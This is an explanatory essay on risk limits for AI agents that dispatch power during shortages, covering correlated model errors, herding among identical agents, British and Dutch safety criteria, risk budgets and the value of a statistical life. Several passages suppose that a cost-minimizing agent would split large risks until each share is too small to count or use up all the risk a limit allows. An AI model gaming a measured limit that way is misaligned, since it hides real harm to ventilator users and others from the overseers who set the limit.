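That reason is much weaker when disasters are rare, however. Over 1,000 independent shortages, always choosing A would kill about 200 people, while always choosing B would have a 39 percent chance of killing at least 300. It would take around 100,000 shortages before B was 99 percent likely to have killed fewer people. One grid with two shortages a year would take 50,000 years to reach that number. A vendor whose software ran a thousand such grids would reach it in 50 years, provided that blackouts on different grids were independent. A regulator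 can still prefer B because it has fewer expected deaths per shortage (0.15 rather than 0.2), but that preference doesn't depend on the argument from repetition.

Thoma explicitly assumes that her repeated cases are independent. Suppose instead that all hundred rescue centers run the same model, and it misjudges the second kind of accident in the same way everywhere. In the worst case, the centers all succeed or all fail. Gambling still saves 150 people on average, but half the time it saves nobody. The designer then faces the coordinator's choice multiplied by a hundred, so caution is as reasonable as it was for the coordinator. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of centers raises the chance of saving fewer than 100 people to roughly one in six.

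### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models tend to be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests and 42 percent on another, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher rate, 87 percent. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. A utility that asks several models to check one another may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

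Forecasting is closer to what an infrastructure agent does, since the case for option B rests on an estimate of a rare event. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent if more accurate models have more correlated errors. A shared misjudgment would lead two grids to run thin reserves on the same cold evening, and both could black out if one weather front stopped plants on each.

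Agents can also all make the same choice when they compete for something scarce. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty agents built on one GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip takes 60 minutes when traffic divides evenly. When the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before, the typical trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents took the other one, and the typical trip took 95 minutes. Any one of those agents could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of twenty people who got the same warning averaged about 62 minutes.

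Ezaki and colleagues split the average travel time into two parts:

60 + 160 × [(average share choosing the less-crowded road − ½)² + variance of that share]

If the agents chose independently, adding more of them would shrink the variance but would not reduce a bias they all share. Under the warning, that shared bias caused nearly all of the delay. The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for agents built on Claude Haiku or Gemini, and turning on reasoning brought the GPT agents down to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents built on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning. Agents can also go wrong without false or alarming information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents given only correct evidence still left capacity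 unused, because those with the same input acted with the same probabilities.

### The same problem on a grid

Electricity users can end up acting together without any language model. Some large users pay charges based on their consumption during the grid's peak hours, and they buy alerts that predict those hours. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that relying on common forecasts may make these users act together and reduce the benefit to the grid. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026) cites simulations in which smart appliances and electric cars respond to the same price and create a new peak. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine a similar chain in the energy market. A favorable forecast prompts trading bots to buy, other bots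 copy them, and news of the rising price draws in more buyers. This hypothetical scenario does not show how likely such a chain is.

Shared instructions can also be a common cause. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, put nine language models in charge of a simulated home during power outages, then had an automatic tool rewrite the models' instructions. Under the new instructions, six of the models left more charge in the electric car but supplied less of the power needed by critical devices, which in the study include breathing machines. In the worst case, the share of critical demand met fell from 84 to 62 percent. The experiment covered one home at a time, but if a company sent the same instructions to a million homes, critical devices in all of them could lose power on the same night.

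The evidence for using a variety of models as a remedy is mixed. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) let small groups of agents decide, round by round, whether to draw on a limited resource such as energy. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by independent coin tosses would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent. The runs differed in other ways, so size may not explain the gap between the models.

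In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) mixed seven agents built on small, old models from three families. Diverse agents that learned from experience caused more overloads than coin tosses did when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but fewer overloads when there was more room. Johnson attributes this to the size of the blocs that move together, because each bloc adds roughly the square of its size to the variance. Blocs of three, three and one add 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, while a single bloc of seven adds 49.

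Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical cheap software. In the baseline that did so well, each agent tosses its own coin, with the odds set to match the available capacity. Identical software that reached the same answer in every car would instead behave like the bloc of seven. The benefit under scarcity comes from the agents deciding independently, and buying from several vendors does not guarantee this if their models make the same mistakes.

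A coordinator can also break up a bloc by treating its members differently. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only five of twenty agents and travel times to the rest, the typical trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did. On a grid, a coordinator could similarly decide which regions may run thin reserves on a given evening, instead of letting each region's agent decide for itself from the same forecast.

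Suppose ten regions like the one in the winter shortage case all choose option B on the same night. If their blackouts are independent, there is about a 1 in 200 chance that at least one region loses power, and practically no chance that all ten do. If one shared error would black out all ten, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of 3,000 deaths. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 1.5 and the average resident's risk is about 1 in 27 million, so an agent that checked only those two figures could not tell the cases apart.

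## Official limits on individual and societal risk

Safety regulators have long limited both the risk to each person and the risk that many people die at once. They wrote most of these limits for chemical plants, nuclear sites and dikes, where the danger stays much the same from day to day. An infrastructure agent adds a little risk with each decision, so a designer cannot simply reuse the same limits.

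A limit on individual risk alone would not be enough. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, such a death happens about once a century. If it sells 10 million, about 100 people die each year, although no driver's risk has changed. A vendor that sells the same dispatch software to many grids could multiply deaths in the same way.

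### The British framework

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, including dangers that workplaces create for the public. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes three criteria for deciding how much safety is enough. An equity criterion guarantees everyone a minimum level of protection, usually by limiting the risk to any individual. A utility criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its monetary cost. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

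HSE found that none of the three kinds of rule works everywhere. Equity rules often make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Utility rules set no limit on the risk to any one person. Technology rules, if applied everywhere, would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

HSE adopted a framework called the tolerability of risk, which combines all three criteria in a scale with three regions. Under the equity criterion, an activity in the top, unacceptable region has to change or stop however useful it is, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the tolerable region below it, people tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. Risks in the bottom, broadly acceptable region resemble those that people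 ignore in daily life. Inspectors rarely ask for more precautions there, but operators still have to take any that are reasonably practicable. Costs and benefits settle most questions in the lower two regions, and standards of good technology apply in all three.

"Tolerable" describes the attitude of society as a whole, and HSE states that some people who bear a tolerable risk might never agree to it. A ventilator user whose district loses power for everyone else's benefit could well be one of them.

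With rare exceptions, workers should not face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for any large part of their working lives. When an activity endangers the public for the sake of society as a whole, the limit for each person is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk of 1 in a million a year or less is broadly acceptable for both workers and the public. According to TU Delft's figures, constant exposure to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens a person's life expectancy by about 117 days, and a risk of 1 in a million shortens it by about one day.

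HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000. The public's risk from gas in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants, many of them young. An average across the whole population does not show this concentration of risk, just as a regional average does not show the risk to people on medical equipment.

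For societal risk, engineers draw an FN curve, a graph of how often events kill N or more people for each value of N. A regulator can add a criterion line that the curve should not cross. HSE gives one point on such a line. At a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. After some improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE turned their judgment into a general limit. HSE cautions that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It also fits best where people have some choice about whether to accept the hazard. A blackout is at least as different from a chemical explosion as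 a dam failure is, and a region has little choice about having a power grid. A designer could start from this number, but would be unwise to defend it as an established standard for grids.

### Costs that are grossly out of proportion

Even an operator within the limits must keep reducing risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. This British duty is called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous sites, takes the cost of a precaution, subtracts whatever it saves the operator, and divides by the number of deaths it would prevent. It then compares the result with the value of preventing a death, which it puts at about £1 million and which economists derive from what people will pay for safety. The ratio of the two is the disproportion factor, so a precaution that costs £3 million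 for each death it prevents has a factor of 3.

The maximum factor depends on how high the risk already is. When a risk is close to broadly acceptable, the operator must take any precaution with a factor of up to 1, or perhaps 2, because the estimates are rough. At the boundary of the unacceptable region, the operator can refuse a precaution because of its cost only if the factor is at least 10. Inspectors use their judgment between those two points.

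Suppose a utility chooses option A for the same district in both of a winter's shortages, so that each ventilator user there faces a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year. At £1 million per death, removing that risk is worth £10,000 a year for each user. With a factor of 10, the utility should be willing to spend up to £100,000 a year on each of them, and a battery that runs a ventilator for six hours surely costs far less. Under ALARP, the utility should therefore buy forty batteries in the autumn. An agent that only ranks the options available during a shortage would not consider buying them in advance.

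ALARP also has a rule for precautions that move danger from one group to another. HSE gives the example of a plant that stores a chemical in drums instead of one large tank. This makes the neighbors safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger. The operator has to subtract the added risk from the benefit, to the extent that it controls that risk. On the winter grid, switching from option B to option A would prevent 0.15 expected deaths across the region but add 0.2 in one district, so A would not count as a precaution. Switching from B to C would still prevent 0.13 expected deaths on balance. The subtraction does not account for how concentrated the added risk is, so only the individual limit protects the people who bear it.

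HSE also tells inspectors that estimates of how often an accident happens may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the blackout in option B is ten times less likely than the engineers think, B has 0.015 expected deaths and is slightly better than option C. If it is ten times more likely, B has 1.5 expected deaths and is much worse than option A. When the uncertainty is large or the worst outcome would kill many people, HSE advises taking any precaution that looks reasonable on its face.

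### What is in force in late 2026

The British figures still apply, but the cost test may change. By June 2025, HSE had moved the 2001 document to the National Archive and was rewriting the framework as web pages, but did not intend to change its principles. It was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites, links its own framework to the same document (ONR, 2017).

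Critics of slow regulation in the nuclear industry are pressing for change. In November 2025, a government taskforce proposed replacing the "grossly disproportionate" test with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. Burges Salmon, a law firm, traces the idea to a court's remark in *Quantum v Baker* that the gross disproportion test was "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, consult in the summer and settle any changes by the end of the year. It also promised that an expert panel would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026, without reopening HSE's framework or its numbers for other industries.

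Progress has been slow. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported an outside assessment that found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations and some work on risk definitions more than 90 days late. In July, ONR invited comments on its revised safety assessment principles, which inspectors use to judge nuclear sites. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

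Even a plain proportionality test, with a factor of about 1, would support spending £10,000 a year on each ventilator user in option A, so the case for batteries would still hold after the reform. The reform also wouldn't change who has the duty to reduce risk. ONR tells its inspectors that the operator has this duty and that a court may make the final decision on whether the operator has met it. A utility that bought dispatch software would presumably keep the same duty, whatever the vendor promised about the software's limits.

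### The Dutch limits

Dutch rules for hazardous industry define individual risk by location. TU Delft describes it as the chance per year that an average, unprotected person would die if they never left a given spot. Planners can then draw contours of equal risk on a map. The limit for homes and schools is 1 in a million a year, a hundred times stricter than the British limit for the public. Existing small offices near a plant may face a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, though the authorities should aim for 1 in a million there too.

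The Dutch criterion line is steeper than a line that treats all expected deaths alike. It allows accidents that kill *N* or more people no more often than

0.001 / *N*² per year

so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. A plant that could kill 10 people may have such an accident once in 100,000 years, and a plant that could kill 100 may have one once in 10 million years. The larger plant thus gets a tenth of the smaller plant's expected deaths. This is catastrophe aversion written into a rule. Engineers call the 2 in the formula the slope of the line, and a line with a slope of 1 would allow both plants the same expected deaths.

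According to TU Delft, local authorities can allow a plant that crosses the line, but they have to justify any plant they allow, even one that stays below it. The line may matter less now, because the Dutch planning law that took effect in January 2024 deals with group risk mainly through mapped zones around hazardous sites.

For floods, a Dutch advisory committee on water defenses developed a method that applies three tests and uses the strictest. The individual test starts from a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, roughly a young man's risk of dying in traffic, and multiplies it by a policy factor, β. This factor is 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose freely, and 0.01 for a nearby factory, which they neither choose nor benefit from. It is 0.1 for flooding, because people who live behind a dike do not choose the danger but do benefit from living in a prosperous delta. The individual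 limit for floods is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year. If a flood kills one in ten of the people exposed to it, the dike may fail at most once in 10,000 years.

The societal test applies to the whole country:

*E* + 3σ ≤ 100β

Here *E* is the expected number of deaths per year and σ is the standard deviation. Adding three standard deviations penalizes rare disasters. A machine with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person has the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, as a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people at once. The machine's standard deviation is about 0.1 and the plant's is about 1.0, so the machine scores 0.31 and the plant scores 3.01.

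TU Delft gives the plant a standard deviation of only 0.1, because its formula for the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*, where *p* is the chance of the accident. That formula would suit 100 people who die independently of one another. When one accident kills all of them, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*². The correction matters because the squared *N* is what makes the criterion line steep. For a rare accident, σ is close to *N*√*p*. With 100 independent areas of the same kind, the national σ is ten times as large. If we ignore *E*, which is small by comparison, and set β to 0.1, the test becomes

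*p* ≤ 0.11 / *N*²

for each area. With the uncorrected variance, the slope would have been 1.

The method's last test is economic. It sets protection at the point where further spending on dikes would exceed the expected flood damage it prevents, so it requires more protection where a flood would destroy more. In TU Delft's example, the individual test is the strictest for small areas where a flood would kill up to about ten people. Where a flood would kill 1,000, the societal test is the strictest and allows a flood only about once in 9 million years. The economic test is the strictest for some of the areas in between. Since 2017, the Netherlands has had flood standards based on this kind of risk assessment, each set as a tolerable probability that the defenses fail.

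Taking the strictest of several tests appeals to people who worry about trade-offs, because the individual limit applies no matter how much money or how many other lives could be saved by exceeding it. Engineers designing a dike can always meet all three tests by building it higher, but an agent managing a power shortage has a fixed supply, and every option may fail at least one test.

### What is wrong with criterion lines

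*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that criterion lines can give inconsistent and unreasonable verdicts. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with an artificially lax line, which allows accidents with *N* or more deaths 1/*N* times a year. One system kills 10 people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once every hundred years. Both exactly touch the line, so each is just tolerable.

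A regulator could also judge the two systems together and double the allowance because there are two of them. Across the pair, accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year, and the doubled line allows 0.2. Accidents that kill 100 happen 0.01 times a year, and the line allows 0.02. The pair never uses more than 55 percent of its allowance, although each system alone had reached its limit. If the regulator instead kept the original line for the pair, the pair would be 10 percent over the limit at ten deaths. The danger is the same however the systems are grouped, so a company that runs ten regional grids could pass or fail depending on whether the regulator counts one system or ten.

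The verdicts can be unreasonable because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. A plant that kills exactly ten people 0.11 times a year fails against the same line, with 1.1 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve runs exactly along the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 passes, even though it has about 7.5 expected deaths a year.

Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimize expected disutility, which they would calculate by giving each size of accident a harm score, multiplying it by how often such accidents happen, and adding up the results. This measure stays consistent when someone merges or splits systems, because the total for two systems is the sum of their separate totals. A regulator who is averse to catastrophes can give 300 deaths in one night more than 300 times the score of one death. Choosing the scores is difficult,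 but setting the slope of a criterion line involves a similar choice.

HSE concedes that the FN method has drawbacks but, with few alternatives available, calls it a helpful tool "if used sensibly". The curves let people compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters society already lives with. HSE also leaves less room for regrouping by defining the unit it judges, such as all of one company's plant on one site, or a whole pipeline. Inspectors can use a line reasonably well as a screen for where to look harder, since neither the British nor the Dutch approach lets an operator relax its efforts once it is below the line.

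This last defense is weaker for an agent. Human engineers rarely design a plant whose risk runs along the line at every point, because they have no reason to. Software that minimizes cost and treats the line as its only safety constraint is likely to use up whatever risk the line allows, and could end up like the plant with 7.5 expected deaths. Requiring the agent to keep reducing a harm score, with the line as an upper limit, would avoid this.

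### Risks that seem too small to count

Under many American rules, officials disregard a risk if its probability is low enough. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require cleanup of an old waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk is below 1 in a million. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold the flood that has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, without accounting for larger floods. These rules are called de minimis tests, and Adler argues in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that moral theory gives them little support.

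Someone who wants the policy with the best expected result, and who can calculate without effort or error, would weight each possible outcome in proportion to its probability, however small. A rule that rounds small probabilities down to zero will sometimes pick a worse policy, so this person would have no reason to use it. Adler argues that this holds whether one cares about welfare in general or only about health, and that rights-based views do not justify the tests either.

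Option B has 0.15 expected deaths, but it gives the average resident less than a 1 in 10 million chance of death, so an agent that ignored risks of that size would conclude that running reserves thin harms nobody. If each of the region's 4 million people bore a 1 in a million risk of death a year, the British threshold for broadly acceptable risk, four would die in an average year. An agent built to minimize the harm it counts would also learn to split large risks until each share was too small to count.

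Adler leaves open two practical defenses of numerical risk cutoffs. People have limited time and attention, and rules for officials may need clear cutoffs because vague duties are hard to enforce. Software weakens the first defense because it can multiply a small risk by 4 million without effort, but someone still has to estimate that risk. Adler accepts that any analyst must leave out some unlikely models of how the world works, and an agent that simulates a grid must leave out most combinations of failures. On the second defense, he points out that compliance with a numerical cutoff can also be hard to check, because people can dispute the estimate.

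The British framework avoids the worst of the problem because operators must still take reasonably practicable precautions against broadly acceptable risks. That may change for nuclear sites. The UK government asked its expert panel to consider whether risks at or below that level should count as already "as low as reasonably practicable" unless there are compelling reasons to think otherwise, which comes close to a de minimis test. It complained that the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from a site, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources, and that the resulting upgrades bring no health benefit. But the government also kept the standard model of radiation, in which every dose adds risk in proportion to its size. On that model, tiny doses to millions of people add up in the same way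 as the harm in option B.

### The limits applied to the shortage

The table shows what happens when the agent uses each option once in a year. It applies the British and Dutch limits for industrial sites as proxies for limits on a grid.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the most exposed people | 1 in 200 | up to 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| British individual limit (1 in 10,000 a year) | Exceeded 50 times over | Met | Met |
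| Chance of 50 or more deaths together | None | 1 in 2,000 | Practically none |
| British societal limit (1 in 5,000 a year) | Met | Exceeded 2.5 times over | Met |
| Risk to the average person in the place affected | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Dutch location limit (1 in a million a year) | Exceeded 10 times over | Met | Met |

Option A breaks the individual limit, and option B breaks the societal one. With two shortages a year, option B would exceed the British societal limit by a factor of five and the Dutch criterion line, which allows an accident with 300 deaths only once in 90 million years, by a factor of about 90,000.

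Option C passes with little margin. Two cuts in a year bring a ventilator user's risk to the limit of 1 in 10,000, and a third raises it to about 1 in 6,700. The option passes only if a short cut is much safer than its length suggests. If risk were proportional to the length of the cut, each user would face a risk of 1 in 2,000 from the first cut, five times the limit. If the 400 people at risk all owned the same faulty battery, they might die together, which would make C a societal risk as well.

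The results for individual risk depend on whose risk the agent measures. HSE tells inspectors to consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk, here the ventilator users. The Dutch definition uses an average person, so an agent that followed it could cut the same ten districts ten times a year before it reached the limit. By then, each ventilator user would have faced a risk of 1 in 2,000.

When rotation is impossible, the limits do not help the agent choose between A and B. Both are unacceptable, and the sizes of the two breaches cannot be compared because a limit on one person's risk and a limit on disasters have no common unit. The breaches do show that the utility should have bought batteries or more reserve capacity before the winter.

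### From yearly limits to running budgets

All of these limits are yearly, but an agent handles shortages one at a time. Each 36-minute cut adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, so an agent that checked each cut separately against the 1 in 10,000 limit would approve every one. After ten cuts to the same districts in a year, it would have logged ten approvals and no breach, although ventilator users there would have faced five times the risk the limit allows.

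The remedy is to treat the limit as a budget. For each person, or at least each address with medical equipment, the agent would keep a running total of the risk its decisions had added over the past twelve months. Before a new cut, it would add the estimated risk to the total and look for another district if the result exceeded 1 in 10,000. Simple addition is accurate enough when the risks are this small. The twelve-month period should move forward each day, because a budget that reset every January would allow two cuts in late December and two more a week later.

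A budget of this kind changes how the agent rotates cuts. The region has 200 districts of 20,000 people, and each shortage requires cutting power to ten of them. If each district can take two cuts a year, an agent that always chooses the same ten uses up their budget after two shortages. An agent that rotates through all 200 can cover forty shortages a year within the limit.

Societal risk needs a separate budget. One six-hour use of option B adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster, which is two and a half years' allowance under the British limit. If the danger is the same in every hour, the agent could run with thin reserves for 2.4 hours a year. It might use all 2.4 hours in the first shortage and rotate the other 3.6 hours through six districts. This would stay within both budgets but lead to 0.072 expected deaths, more than three times as many as option C. A budget only sets a maximum,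 so the agent still needs a principle like ALARP to make it choose the safer of two permitted plans.

The agent also needs instructions for when the individual risk budget runs out. Suppose only ten districts can take part in rotation and a third shortage arrives. Another round of option C would put 400 people slightly over the individual limit, with 0.02 expected deaths. If the designer had made the individual budget absolute, the agent would have to choose option B, which would exceed the societal limit and has 0.15 expected deaths. The British framework allows for exceptional reasons, and HSE describes its numbers as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. For software, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as exceptional and whom the agent must ask.

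The totals are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. If the true risk of a brief cut is ten times what the agent believes, the recorded risk from two cuts is 1 in 10,000 when the person has actually faced 1 in 1,000. Whoever supplies the estimate in effect decides how strict the limit is. The agent should use cautious estimates and, when better evidence arrives, correct past entries as well as future ones.

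One agent's records may also omit risks from other sources. A power agent and a water agent could each stay within a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 but together expose the same household to twice that. British nuclear policy has had a similar gap because site operators have not had to consider how their precautions affect one another's programs. The UK government plans to close this gap for defense and decommissioning work by allocating risk centrally and giving one body the final decision.

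The Dutch flood method offers a formula for such a division. If there are 100 areas, each may have a disaster of a given size one-hundredth as often as a single area with the whole national allowance could. The formula assumes that the areas fail independently. If 100 grids ran the same software and one mistake blacked them all out, the standard deviation of the national total would be ten times higher than with independent failures. The limit for each grid would then need to be another hundred times stricter. A regulator would therefore need to know how often the grids fail together before setting a limit for any of them.

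## What studies of willingness to pay say a life is worth

Official limits don't provide a way to rank options A and B, but economists can compare them by converting both dangers into money. They mainly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount of money people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction.

Suppose 100,000 people each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $13 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in its guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The EPA has proposed dropping the term because it can be misread that way. It would prefer to state the value of reducing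 the risk of death by one in a million, which is $13 in this example.

### Wages and surveys

Wage studies measure how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If two jobs need the same skills, but one pays $1,300 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the implied VSL is again $13 million. In *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2012), Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues followed American men from 1993 to 2001 and matched their wages with death rates in their industries and occupations. Their estimates ran from $4 million to $10 million, a much narrower range than in earlier work.

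The main bias in such studies arises because people who take dangerous jobs differ from those who don't. A careful roofer may earn more than the average roofer because he is good at his job, and also run less risk. Comparing the same man before and after he changes jobs removes the effect of any trait that stays fixed, but it does not help if he doesn't know how dangerous either job is. We can also learn little from a sample of working men about people who depend on ventilators at home.

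Researchers can survey anyone about any risk, but the answers are hypothetical and often barely change with the size of the risk. If people offer $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and the same amount to remove a risk twice as large, the implied VSL falls without justification from $13 million to $6.5 million.

In *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues asked 78 people in four British cities about trade-offs between risks rather than about money. Each person chose which of two causes of death they would rather see become slightly more likely, typically by 10 or 30 in 50 million, then said how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other cause. Someone who is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million from fire and an extra 20 in 50 million from a car crash must mind each unit of fire risk twice as much. Participants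 made the choices first without knowing the causes and then with the causes named, so the difference between the two rounds measured dread.

People clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. But they cared less about a cause when its existing risk was low, and the two effects roughly canceled. Chilton and colleagues therefore recommended using £1.38 million, Britain's value for road deaths at the time, for all the causes they studied.

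That recommendation depends on accepting both effects. An extra 10 in 50 million risk of death reduces a person's chance of survival by the same amount whether their existing risk is high or low, so caring less about it when the existing risk is low looks like a mistake. If a designer corrected for that but kept the effect of dread, a death in a frightening regional blackout might deserve a higher price than a death on the road. The simplest course is to correct for both effects and give every death the same price.

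### The official figures in 2026

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current figure took effect in March 2026. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen because prices and real incomes grew.

EPA still recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million today when adjusted only for inflation. It applies the same figure regardless of the age or income of the people at risk. The figure comes from 26 studies, 21 of them on wages, that EPA reviewed in the 1990s. In its guidelines for economists, EPA (2024) concedes that some of its older evidence may reflect outdated preferences. Newer evidence is plentiful. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental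 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites a review of 277 studies covering 49 countries.

British officials usually speak of the value of preventing a fatality, and they raise it as prices and incomes grow. Updating the £1.38 million from 2004 prices gives roughly £2.5 million to £3 million today, less than a third of DOT's figure. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the American values are based mostly on wages and the British one on surveys. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, with figures for 2024/25, splits the cost of each injury or death into financial and human parts. HSE advises analysts to test how much their conclusions change when the values change.

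### When an agency stops pricing deaths

EPA has a VSL but no longer applies it to fine particles and ozone, the two pollutants that account for most of the deaths its air rules prevent. In its economic analysis of new limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing these pollutants, but would still count the tons emitted. EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision" because they often used one national average benefit for every ton of pollution, although the harm depends on the weather and on who lives downwind. It also considers the health effects harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner.

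The complaint about national averages has some merit, but better local modeling would address it. Resources for the Future, a research institute, replies that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that expert panels found no level of fine particles below which the risk disappears. Its economists also object that EPA did not treat uncertain costs the same way. The turbine analysis put the rule's net savings at $34 million to $87 million over eight years, using a 3 percent discount rate, but gave no dollar figure for health. The stricter 2024 proposal had put health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

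EPA took the same approach when it repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Two challenges to that repeal reached a federal appeals court in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost from the power-plant rollback at more than double EPA's estimated savings.

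An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetizing a health effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it, and that pricing would resume once the models met the agency's standards. An official can weigh tons of pollution against dollars, but when software minimizes a sum of dollars, a harm without a price adds nothing to the sum. If engineers left out the blackout deaths in option B because the estimate was too uncertain, they would get the same result as with a de minimis test. Including a wide range of values for those deaths would be much safer than leaving them out.

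### Whether a hundred deaths together are worse

A price per death makes 300 deaths in one night exactly 300 times as bad as one death. Whether the public agrees has long been disputed.

In a 1982 note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested the two preferences that Keeney had shown to conflict. They asked people to compare the certain death of one unknown member of a group of *N* people with an independent 1/*N* risk for everyone in it. Both options have one expected death, but in a large group the independent risks carry a 37 percent chance of no deaths, 37 percent of one and 26 percent of two or more. A majority preferred the certain single death, which the researchers interpreted as catastrophe aversion outweighing a preference for equal risk.

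The result is weaker than it sounds. If chance picks the single victim, everyone faces a 1/*N* risk under both options, so nobody had to give up equal chances to avoid a larger accident. The "catastrophe" would also rarely have killed more than four or five people.

Later work mostly points the other way. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found little support for paying extra to prevent many deaths in one accident on the London Underground. People did value preventing a death on the Underground more than preventing one on the road, partly because passengers have so little control. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) gave lay people and hazard experts choices involving between 1 and 100 deaths. Neither group showed an aversion to the larger accidents.

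Wording may account for some of the conflict. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment about a hypothetical disease that threatens 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72 percent of respondents chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone, but when the same options were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. An engineer who asked customers to choose between options A and B could probably get either answer by changing the wording.

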